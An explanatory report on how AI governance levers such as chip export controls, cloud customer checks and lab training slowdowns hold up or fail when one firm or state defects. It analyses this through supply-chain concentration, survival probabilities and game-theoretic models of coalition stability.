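# How AI governance levers fail when one firm or state walks away

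## AI governance levers and the actors behind them

AI governance is the use of laws, company policies and agreements between firms or states to steer how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier labs, the companies that train AI models among the most capable yet trained. A lever is any means a government or company can use to change how advanced AI is built, sold or used, such as a rule requiring chip exporters to hold a licence.

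The US government can stop a US company from shipping AI chips abroad by refusing it a licence, and nobody else has to agree. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX backed the idea of labs agreeing to slow the training of their next models. If four labs made such an agreement, each would slow down on the understanding that the other three would too. If one returned to full speed after a month, it would gain a lead and give the others a reason to follow, and the agreement might be worth very little by the end of the year.

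The licence refusal is a single-actor lever, which works if one government or company applies it, whatever others do. The slowdown is a coalition lever, which works only while several independent firms or states apply it together.

Whether a state can use a lever alone can depend on its purpose. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry*. It can keep refusing licences for American chips by itself. To stop China from getting comparable chips from any source, it needs the help of the countries that sell chipmaking machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the think tank AEI, reports that Chinese firms are already starting to make near-frontier chips on older imported machines.

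### Members, defectors and outsiders

A coalition member is essential if the lever would stop working without it because nobody else could take its place in time. The Netherlands is essential to keeping the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, since the only company that makes them is Dutch.

Defection means breaking with the coalition, either openly (exit) or in secret (cheating). A lab exits if it announces that it is resuming training, and cheats if it stays in the agreement on paper while running a large training job in a data centre nobody inspects. The other members can respond to an exit the same day, but they may not learn of cheating until the model is finished.

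Holdouts and free riders can also cause trouble for a coalition without breaking a promise. A holdout withholds its consent, or threatens to, in order to get better terms. The Dutch government moved towards this role in November 2026 over the MATCH Act, a US bill that would press allies to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the government opposed the bill's reach beyond US borders and might consider countermeasures, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays Bloomberg and Reuters. A free rider benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. If four labs slowed down and a fifth kept training, the fifth would share in whatever safety the slowdown produced and gain ground on the other four.

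### The supply chain, from machines to models

Many of the levers people discuss act on computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity. Sellers can keep chips away from a buyer, which is much harder to do with a file. Regulators can measure and verify compute. Finally, a few firms dominate several steps in making the chips. The paper also lists weak points: better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, some dangerous narrow models need little compute, and controls give their targets a motive to evade them or build a separate supply chain.

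The chain begins with the makers of chipmaking tools. Chip factories print circuit patterns on silicon discs with light, a process called lithography, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks it as the largest toolmaker overall, ahead of Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. ASML shipped just 48 EUV machines in 2025, and 131 of the older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) type, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

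ASML gets most of the attention, but lithography is only one of many steps in chipmaking. Another machine has to coat the silicon with a light-sensitive chemical before printing and develop the pattern afterwards. The Japanese firm Tokyo Electron held 91% of the market for these machines in 2025, according to the investor research service Envalith. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, examined the other steps using data from about 2021 and found many where one or two firms held most of the market. Lin also warned against treating them all alike. Few suppliers make the furnaces that grow silicon crystals, for example, but the furnaces are fairly simple, and another country could probably learn to build them.

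The next actors are the foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC took 75% of contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for South Korea's Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Those shares include plenty of older, simpler chips, so they are only a rough guide to who can make the best ones. Samsung and Intel compete with TSMC at the newest generation, which the industry labels 2 nanometres, and both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But the same article describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity, so the two seem unlikely to be able to take over TSMC's orders at short notice. SMIC is further behind and has no EUV machines, but AEI expects China's several hundred DUV machines to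 be capable of printing millions of high-end chips in 2026, which the technology company Huawei would package into AI processors.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Samsung's share was 15% a year earlier, which suggests that one memory maker can take business from another within about a year. China's CXMT does not appear in Counterpoint's high-bandwidth table, though its share of ordinary memory rose from 4% to 10% over the same period.

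Chip designers decide what a processor does and pay a foundry to make it. Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the AI computing power that the main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google supplied about 22%, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei supplied 5% or less each. This stage is becoming less concentrated because the big cloud companies now design their own chips. But Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) points out that TSMC makes those chips too, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on the same factories.

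Cloud providers put the chips in data centres and rent out their use. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta has no cloud business and uses its chips itself. For the others, renting to AI companies is a large part of the cloud business, so they are well placed to see who is using a lot of computing power. *Governance Targets*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes how they could check customers' identities and intentions, much as banks do, and report suspicious patterns.

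The frontier labs are at the end of the chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them, all American-owned, and estimates the computing power each was using in December 2025. The unit is one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The list leaves out Chinese developers.

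OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. In principle, a cloud provider could therefore cut off a lab. But cloud providers and labs are becoming less distinct. SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Anthropic and SpaceX had both entered the top ten cloud infrastructure companies for the first time.

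A slowdown would probably have to include more than five labs, since Epoch AI also found in May 2026 that a lot of AI computing power lies outside the top labs. A new entrant with enough money might be able to rent some of it.

Each of these firms answers to at least one government, and this changes the count.

| Stage | Firms able to work at or near the frontier | Main governments over them |
|---|---|---|
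| Chipmaking tools | One for EUV machines, one or two for several other steps | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| Chip factories | TSMC, Samsung and Intel, with SMIC behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | About five | United States, China |
| Cloud | Five own 71% of AI computing power | United States |
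| Frontier labs | Five large American-owned labs, plus Chinese developers | United States, China |

In the lower half of the table, one government has authority over many firms. Customer checks at cloud companies are a coalition lever while they are voluntary, because they depend on all the competing providers keeping them up. If Congress made the checks compulsory, the United States could apply them to all five of the largest owners. The upper half is harder for any one government to cover. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, Japan and the Netherlands would both need extensive legislative work before they could join a small group of states controlling DUV machines.

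### Why restraint costs something

A member firm or state has a reason to leave because it usually bears the burden of its own restraint, while much of the resulting safety benefits everyone. It may lose revenue or time, or leave computing power idle.

Lost revenue is the easiest cost of withdrawal to measure. ASML earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2025, according to CSIS. Its total revenue was €32.7 billion, so a complete withdrawal would have cost it roughly €9 billion that year. ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20% in 2026. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, counted $38 billion of Chinese purchases from the five big toolmakers in 2024, or 39% of their combined worldwide revenue.

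Companies also fear that the business they give up will fund a competitor. ASML's finance chief said that passing the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of rival machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but TechInsights found that Chinese equipment makers had already benefited where foreign suppliers pulled back after the US-led restrictions. However, the House Select Committee on the CCP noted that some toolmakers do not think they need the Chinese market for long-term growth. A firm's immediate loss of business can therefore be much larger than its long-term loss.

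A lab that delays a release or pauses training mainly loses time and the use of computing power. Two extra months of safety testing delay sales of the new model by two months, and a competitor may reach the customers first. A pause in training is more expensive. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, and according to Epoch AI, roughly half of its capacity went to research and training in 2025. If that split still holds, stopping both would leave about $2 billion worth of computing power a month without its intended use. OpenAI would lose less than that, because it could use some of the capacity to serve customers.

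Falling behind might hurt a lab more than the financial loss. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, which means it doubled about every six months. If a lab stopped adding chips for six months while an equal rival kept up that pace, the lab would end up with half as many chips as the rival.

### Four questions to ask of a lever

Some members of an agreement are essential, meaning it fails if any of them leaves, and there may be far fewer of them than signatories. A ban on selling EUV machines to China depends on one company and the government that regulates it, while a slowdown may depend on every lab near the frontier of AI development. Each additional essential member lowers the odds that all of them will stay, even if each is fairly dependable.

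Whether a member gains by leaving an agreement depends on the revenue or lead it would win and on how the other members would respond. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps show when the member would do better to stay.

Some levers need a particular actor's consent before they can start, so that actor can block them or ask for something in return. That actor may be a legislature or a ministry rather than the firm that would bear the cost.

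Governance levers differ in how much of them survives when one actor leaves. If the Dutch government let ASML sell EUV machines freely, almost nothing would be left of the control on those machines, even if the US and Japan kept their own controls. If one large cloud provider stopped checking its customers, the other providers' checks would still work, although a customer with something to hide would know which provider to use.

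## Counting whom a lever depends on

Judging a lever starts with listing every actor that has to comply for it to work, along with who could replace each one and how long that would take. For example, a government might persuade a large chip seller to refuse an order from a buyer it distrusts. If another seller can fill the order the following week, the lever depends on both sellers, and the first is not a chokepoint.

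A rival outside the coalition counts as a missing member. If the five large American labs agreed to a slowdown, the list of developers it depends on would still have to include any Chinese developer close enough to catch up during it, whether or not anyone had asked that developer to join.

Substitute suppliers weaken levers that work by withholding something, such as chips, but strengthen levers that work by providing something, such as tests of new models for dangerous abilities. If one of several testing firms quits, another can take over its work.

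### How long a replacement takes

The control on selling EUV machines to China will last until China can build its own, provided the Dutch government keeps it in place. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate when that might be. ASML had what could be called pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006, but commercial production with them began only in 2019. The paper's starting estimate is that Chinese EUV machines will reach large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s, and Chinese immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s. The EUV estimate is based on only one past case, and the date could come earlier because Chinese firms can learn from the technical path that ASML had to find for itself.

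News from China since then has not changed the EUV outlook much. The start-up Langdao Silex recently unveiled a prototype EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. But Jo (2026) reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that the prototype performed far below commercial requirements and that experts doubted China could develop a viable machine within a decade. A light source is also just one part of a machine with more than 100,000 components.

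The DUV estimate looks less secure. Less than six weeks after the forecast, China had begun mass-producing its own immersion DUV machines for delivery in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The forecast was about large-scale use, so this doesn't refute it. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put Chinese output at five lithography machines a year. At that rate, China would need about 36 years to build as many DUV machines as the roughly 180 it imported between 2021 and 2024. Output will presumably grow, but China could still take a long time to get from the first substitute to enough of them to matter.

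Market share is a poor guide to whom a lever depends on. ASML has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines and all of the market for EUV machines, yet China already has a DUV machine in production and an EUV prototype, though the prototype has made no chips.

Cloud computing is much easier to replace. If one provider turns a customer away, the customer can split the work among several others or move it to another country, as Ansari pointed out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Splitting is also becoming more practical. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though frontier models are far larger.

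Some levers also take so long to build that their essential members may change before the work is done. With on-chip metering, for example, each AI chip would count the calculations it performs so that inspectors could check how much training a lab had done. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. If work began now, enough chips would be in use some time between 2032 and 2034, shortly before Low and colleagues expect Chinese DUV machines to reach commercial scale.

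AI hardware at least has few manufacturers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared it with the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls because they have both civilian and weapons uses. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

### Best effort, sum, weakest link and threshold

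The number of essential members also depends on how their efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways people can jointly produce a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped provide it. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with the defence of a city. If the strength of the city wall depends on the builders' combined work, the sum of efforts counts. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over the lowest point, the weakest effort counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the best effort counts.

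A threshold good appears only once enough actors take part. The economist Scott Barrett included something close to this in a later classification, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduced. In his scheme, common standards require participation above a threshold, and "mutual restraint" goods, such as the non-use of nuclear weapons, depend on countries not doing something.

A published safety method is a best-effort good, meaning that one lab is enough to produce it and a second lab discovering the same method adds little. AI Impacts put the technical problems of AI safety in this class, alongside defence against asteroids. But other labs still have to adopt the method, so only the publishing is a single-actor lever. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives its owner a commercial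 or strategic reason not to share it.

The value of shared incident reports is roughly the sum of what each lab contributes. Suppose five labs report their accidents and near misses to one another, in roughly equal numbers. If one stops, the others lose about a fifth of the reports and can still learn from the rest. The loss is worse if the lab that leaves is the only one running a certain kind of system, because no other lab can report incidents involving that system.

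Customer checks by chip sellers are a weakest-link good, at least against a determined buyer, who needs only one careless seller. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries, arguing for basic monitoring wherever AI development takes place, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. The weakest link matters less if it is small, since a careless seller with a few hundred chips can't supply a frontier training run.

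A slowdown that needs every leading lab is a threshold good whose threshold is full participation. One lab out of five training at full speed could remove most of the benefit of the other four slowing down, whereas a slightly less careful chip seller makes the checks on chip sales only slightly worse. If a slowdown by any four of the five labs would still be worthwhile, the coalition can tolerate one defection.

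These differences also affect free riding. In theory, people should free ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-effort goods. If the lowest part of the wall is yours, nobody else's work can make up for your laziness, but if only the highest wall matters, you can wait for someone else to build it. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this prediction.

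Weakest-link goods are also the ones that a large membership harms most. In Varian's model, each member gains *v* if the system works and loses *c* for each unit of effort *x*. If *P* is the probability that the system works, the member's expected payoff is *vP* − *cx*. When *P* depends on total effort, the member with the highest ratio of *v* to *c* does all the work and the others free ride. When *P* depends on the lowest effort, the member with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains by doing more than that member.

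If members' costs differ, each new member raises the chance that the group includes someone very keen and someone very reluctant. Systems that depend on the sum of members' efforts therefore become more reliable as they grow, while systems that depend on the weakest link become less reliable. If members were identical, adding more would not change the result in a weakest-link system, but they could still all settle at a low level of effort because each expected the others to do little.

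### The odds that a coalition lasts

The more members a lever depends on, the less likely it is to last. As a rough illustration, suppose each member has a 0.9 probability of holding to the agreement for a year, independently of the others. If all *n* members are essential, the lever lasts the year with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.73 for three members and 0.59 for five.

A lever that needs any four of its five members is much more likely to last. All five stay with probability 0.59, and exactly one leaves with probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.33, because the one that leaves could be any of the five. The lever therefore lasts with probability 0.92. In general, if each of *n* members stays with probability *p* and the lever needs at least *k* of them, the probability that it lasts is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*) for every *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *j*) is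 the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*.

The 0.9 is only an illustration. The three-year figures below also assume that the yearly odds stay the same and that members who leave do not return.

| What has to hold | Lasts one year | Lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| All three members, each at 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| All five members, each at 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Any four of five members, each at 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
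| All five members, each at 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| One actor at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

A lever that needs all five of its members can be less dependable than one that needs a single actor, even if each member is more dependable than that actor. To match a single actor at 0.80, each of the five would need to be at about 0.956. Making one member optional helps more than making all of them somewhat more dependable. With every member at 0.90, the lever's chance of holding for one year is 0.59 if it needs all five and 0.92 if it needs any four. Raising every member to 0.95 while still needing all five increases the chance only to 0.77.

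Adding members can also make a lever more reliable, depending on what happens when they disagree. Ansari describes proposals under which a large training run could start only with cryptographic approval from all, or a majority, of a set of governments. If five governments all had to approve, a single refusal would stop the run. If each had a 0.9 chance of refusing a dangerous run, the probability that at least one would refuse is 0.99999. Under majority rule, three would have to refuse, and the probability falls to 0.99. No prototype of such a system exists, and its designers would have to decide what happens when a government doesn't respond. These probabilities also assume that nobody can get enough chips that work without the required approval.

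### When members leave together

Members' decisions are unlikely to be independent. One US election could change the rules or incentives for all the large American labs and cloud companies at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a shock that makes every member leave, and each member's overall chance of staying is still 0.9. A lever that needs all five members then has a 0.72 chance of lasting the year, compared with 0.59 if their decisions were independent, because the exits are concentrated in fewer years.

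If members share a common cause of exit, simple multiplication is therefore too pessimistic about a lever that needs all of them and too optimistic about one with plenty of spare members. A lever that needs any three of five members would last with probability 0.99 if exits were independent but 0.95 with the shared shock, which makes it about six times as likely to fail. For a lever that needs any four of five, the two effects nearly cancel out, and the probability of lasting is 0.93 with the shock instead of 0.92.

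One exit can also cause the next, and some safety proposals explicitly allow for this. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic that would allow required safeguards to be lowered if another actor passes a capability threshold without them. Such a provision protects a careful lab from falling behind a careless one, but it also lets one lab's behaviour release another from its obligations.

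Suppose the first departure from a five-member coalition lowers each remaining member's chance of staying to 0.7. All four then stay with probability 0.24, and a lever that needs any four of five lasts the year with probability 0.67, down from 0.92. The chain reaction doesn't change the odds for a lever that needs all five, since that lever fails when the first member leaves. Ignoring chain reactions therefore overstates how useful spare members are.

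Doubts about the others can weaken a coalition before anyone has left. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know the threshold for catastrophe or how bad it would be, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. The same could happen to a slowdown if nobody knew whether it needed four labs or six. Then a starting figure of 0.9 per member would be too high.

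A lever that depends on one actor avoids these problems, but that actor can quickly reverse its decision on its own. In October 2023, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above a certain size. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the oversight disappeared with it. A 0.80 probability that such a rule survives the year may be too low in the middle of a president's term and much too high in the year a new president takes office. A law would probably be harder to undo than an order.

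The same point applies to compulsory customer checks at cloud companies. If the rule covers five companies, none of them could simply opt out, so counting them as five independent members would make the lever look too fragile. It would also hide the risk that one repeal could end all five companies' obligations at once.

### Ten levers compared

The table below applies the count to ten levers. The substitute is whoever could supply what a lever withholds or, for a lever that supplies something, whoever could do a departing member's work. Times marked "perhaps" are rough guesses.

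| Lever | Who must hold | Substitutes | Time to substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping EUV machines out of China | ASML and the Dutch government | Chinese toolmakers | Until the late 2030s, by Low and colleagues' starting estimate |
| Keeping immersion DUV machines out of China | ASML, Japan's Nikon and their governments | Chinese toolmakers, and machines already in China | First deliveries due in 2026; commercial scale perhaps in the mid-2030s |
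| Refusing export licences for American AI chips | US government | Huawei and other Chinese designers | Some supply already |
| Keeping high-bandwidth memory out of China | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and their governments | China's CXMT | Perhaps several years |
| Customer checks by chip sellers | Every seller with enough comparable chips | The least careful seller, or a reseller | Perhaps weeks |
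| Voluntary customer checks by cloud providers | Every provider with enough spare capacity | Another provider, another country or the customer's own chips | Perhaps days to weeks |
| On-chip metering | Every major chip designer, and the governments that require it | Older chips without meters | None needed until metered chips spread, which would take 5.5 to 8 years |
| Shared incident reports | Most labs, though none is essential | Other labs' reports | Immediate for common problems; none for a lab's unique systems |
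| Publishing a safety method | One lab | Another lab or a university | Perhaps months to years |
| Slowing down frontier training | Every lab at or near the frontier, including any in China | The next lab behind | Perhaps months |

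## Estimating what a member gains by leaving

Counting members shows only how many can leave without the lever failing. To estimate how likely a member is to leave, one can compare what it gets by staying with what it would get by leaving, given how the others would respond.

Suppose two labs have agreed to slow down. Each can keep to the agreement (restrain) or go back to full speed (race). Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs. If both restrain, each gets the reward, *R*. If both race, each gets the punishment, *P*. If only one races, it gets the temptation payoff, *T*, and the other gets the sucker's payoff, *S*. The numbers in the tables below are invented. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

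### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

In the prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A restrains | 6, 6 | 1, 10 |
| Lab A races | 10, 1 | 3, 3 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (10 instead of 6) or races (3 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by slowing down. An AI race has the same structure if a lab gains more from winning alone than from slowing down together, and falling behind is worse for it than racing side by side. A lab might rank the outcomes this way if it expects the first very capable system to take most of the market and thinks an accident would mostly hurt other people.

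In the stag hunt, *R* > *T* > *P* > *S*. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone.

| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A restrains | 10, 10 | 1, 6 |
| Lab A races | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |

Here a lab wants to do whatever the other does. It prefers a joint slowdown even to winning alone, perhaps because a rushed system could ruin its own business too. The slowdown can still fail if the labs don't trust each other. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that B will, so moderately good evidence about B's behaviour could be enough.

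In chicken, *T* > *R* > *S* > *P*, as when two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A restrains | 6, 6 | 3, 10 |
| Lab A races | 10, 3 | 1, 1 |

Each lab would like to be the only one racing, but if the other is certain to race, it does better by holding back. This is the right model if a second racer would add so much danger that a lab would rather lose than join in. Each lab then also has a reason to convince the other that it can't stop, for example by signing huge contracts for computing power.

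The game therefore depends on whether *T* is larger than *R* and whether *P* is larger than *S*. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and brinkmanship to chicken. These matches are a reasonable starting point, but a particular race could be a different game if the danger is high enough.

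Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out how high. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the fastest possible development speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at the smaller rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous racing is:

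- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both firms earn more by racing together than by keeping pace with safety, so they have no reason to agree to anything.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and keeping pace can both be stable, much as in a stag hunt.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm can gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

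In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, each gets 0.40 (in units of its initial profit flow) if they keep pace together and 0.34 if they race. But against a rival that always races, a firm with a small lead would get 0.3448 by racing immediately and only 0.3396 by slowing until the rival caught up. Misplaced trust would therefore lose the firm only about 0.005, but that is enough to keep both firms racing.

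Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour restraint in this model. The firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### When the others can respond

A slowdown lasts for months or years, so a lab that leaves has to face the others' response. Suppose both labs hold back until one of them races, after which both race forever. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let the discount factor, *δ*, be the weight a lab gives to a payoff one period from now compared with the same payoff today. It is lower if the lab is impatient or thinks the game may end soon.

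A lab that stays gets *R* in every period, which is worth *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + …, or *R*/(1 − *δ*). A lab that leaves gets *T* once and *P* ever after, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Staying is at least as good if

*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The numerator is the immediate gain from leaving, and the denominator is the difference in payoff between racing alone and racing against everyone. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above (*T* = 10, *R* = 6, *P* = 3), the discount factor must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

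This assumes that the other lab notices after one period. If the detection lag is *L* periods, the leaver collects *T* for all of them, and the condition becomes

*δ*^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

| Detection lag (periods) | Lowest discount factor at which cooperation lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.87 |

With these payoffs, a lab leaves if it gives the time when the others respond less than 57% of the weight it gives today. This threshold is the same whether a period is a month or a quarter. If a lab thinks there is an even chance that the race will be over before anyone notices it has cheated, it gives that time at most half the weight, so the agreement fails however patient the lab is.

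*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental AI race in which unsafe development always earns a company more in the current round but makes it more likely to lose everything at the end. After the fifth round, the race has a 0.2 chance of ending each round. In a game with that ending rule, *δ* can't be above 0.8. With the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table, cooperation could then survive a lag of two rounds but not three.

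Fudenberg and Koh also add a lag to their model by assuming that firms see a rival's new AI model only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly races for *L* periods builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps after its rival starts racing too. Restraint cannot last with any lag when hazard is low, can last with any lag when hazard is high, and in most of the range between can last only if the lag is short enough. They suggest that labs could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research.

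The time available for a response can also shrink while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind, with computing power doubling every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years of pause it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have far more chips. Each country therefore has to monitor the other more closely as time passes, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the pause from the start. These dates depend on assumed costs and benefits, but it seems right that the time to respond would shrink under any agreement that stops training without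 stopping chip purchases.

Detection is useful only if the leaver hasn't already gained too much. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how much the first defector would raise its chance of winning the race. That increase is probably easier to estimate than *T* itself. A lab that leaves with half as many chips as its rivals may gain very little, even if nobody notices for months.

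### When there are more than two members

In a coalition with several members, a member thinking of leaving also has to consider whether the rest will carry on without it. In 1983, Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues proposed a stability test for price cartels that also works for other coalitions. A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining.

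Suppose each of five labs can restrain itself for a year. Each lab that does so loses 7 and gives every lab, including itself, a benefit of 3. If *k* labs restrain themselves, each of them gets 3*k* − 7 and each of the others gets 3*k*. A lab that restrains itself alone has a net loss of 4, so without an agreement no lab does.

| Labs restraining | Each restrainer gets | Each other lab gets |
|---|---|---|
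| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | – |

Three labs can form a stable group. If one leaves, the other two would get −1 each by carrying on, so they stop, and the leaver ends up with 0 instead of 2. Neither of the two outsiders wants to join, because each already gets 9 for doing nothing and would get only 5 as the fourth member.

All five labs would benefit if everyone restrained, since each would get 8. But a lab that left would get 12, and the remaining four would still get 5 each, so as a group they would have no reason to stop restraining. A second lab could then raise its own payoff from 5 to 9 by leaving. The exits end only when three labs are still restraining. Together the five labs then get 24, compared with 40 under full restraint.

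The threat of collapse can therefore deter exits, whereas a lab that knows the others will carry on has more reason to leave. This complicates the earlier case for spare members, which assumed that having them wouldn't change anyone's chance of leaving. Spare members are most useful against exits that have no strategic motive, such as those caused by a bankruptcy or a change of government. They may do harm if members leave in order to free-ride.

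The five labs could try to fix this by announcing that everyone will stop if anyone leaves. A lab that believed the threat would expect 0 instead of 12 from leaving, and would stay. But the other four would each lose 5 by carrying out the threat, so a lab considering leaving might reasonably doubt it. A binding clause could change these payoffs. In the three-lab group, the threat is credible without such a clause, but each member is then essential and could use that to bargain for better terms.

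Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) applies this reasoning to environmental treaties. No world authority can force a country to join a treaty or keep to it, so treaties have to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving. The paper uses two models. In the first, countries decide whether to sign. In the second, they interact repeatedly and can renegotiate after a breach. Both models suggest that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

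The UN food agency FAO illustrates Barrett's first model with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Signatories cut pollution by the amount that maximises their joint benefit, so they cut less if a member leaves and more if one joins. Without a treaty, each country gets 3,800. With three signatories, each signatory gets 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. Joining as the fourth signatory would lower an outsider's benefit from 6,200 to 5,600, so the treaty stops at three. This stable treaty raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, which is about 12% of the possible gain, since full cooperation would give 200,000.

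Large stable coalitions exist in some versions of the model, but mainly where they achieve little. In the five-lab example, if restraint cost 13 instead of 7, it would be worthwhile only with all five labs taking part, and any exit would end it. The full group would then be stable, but each lab would gain just 2. When restraint costs little compared with its benefits, a few labs can profitably restrain themselves without the rest, so the others can leave knowing that restraint could continue.

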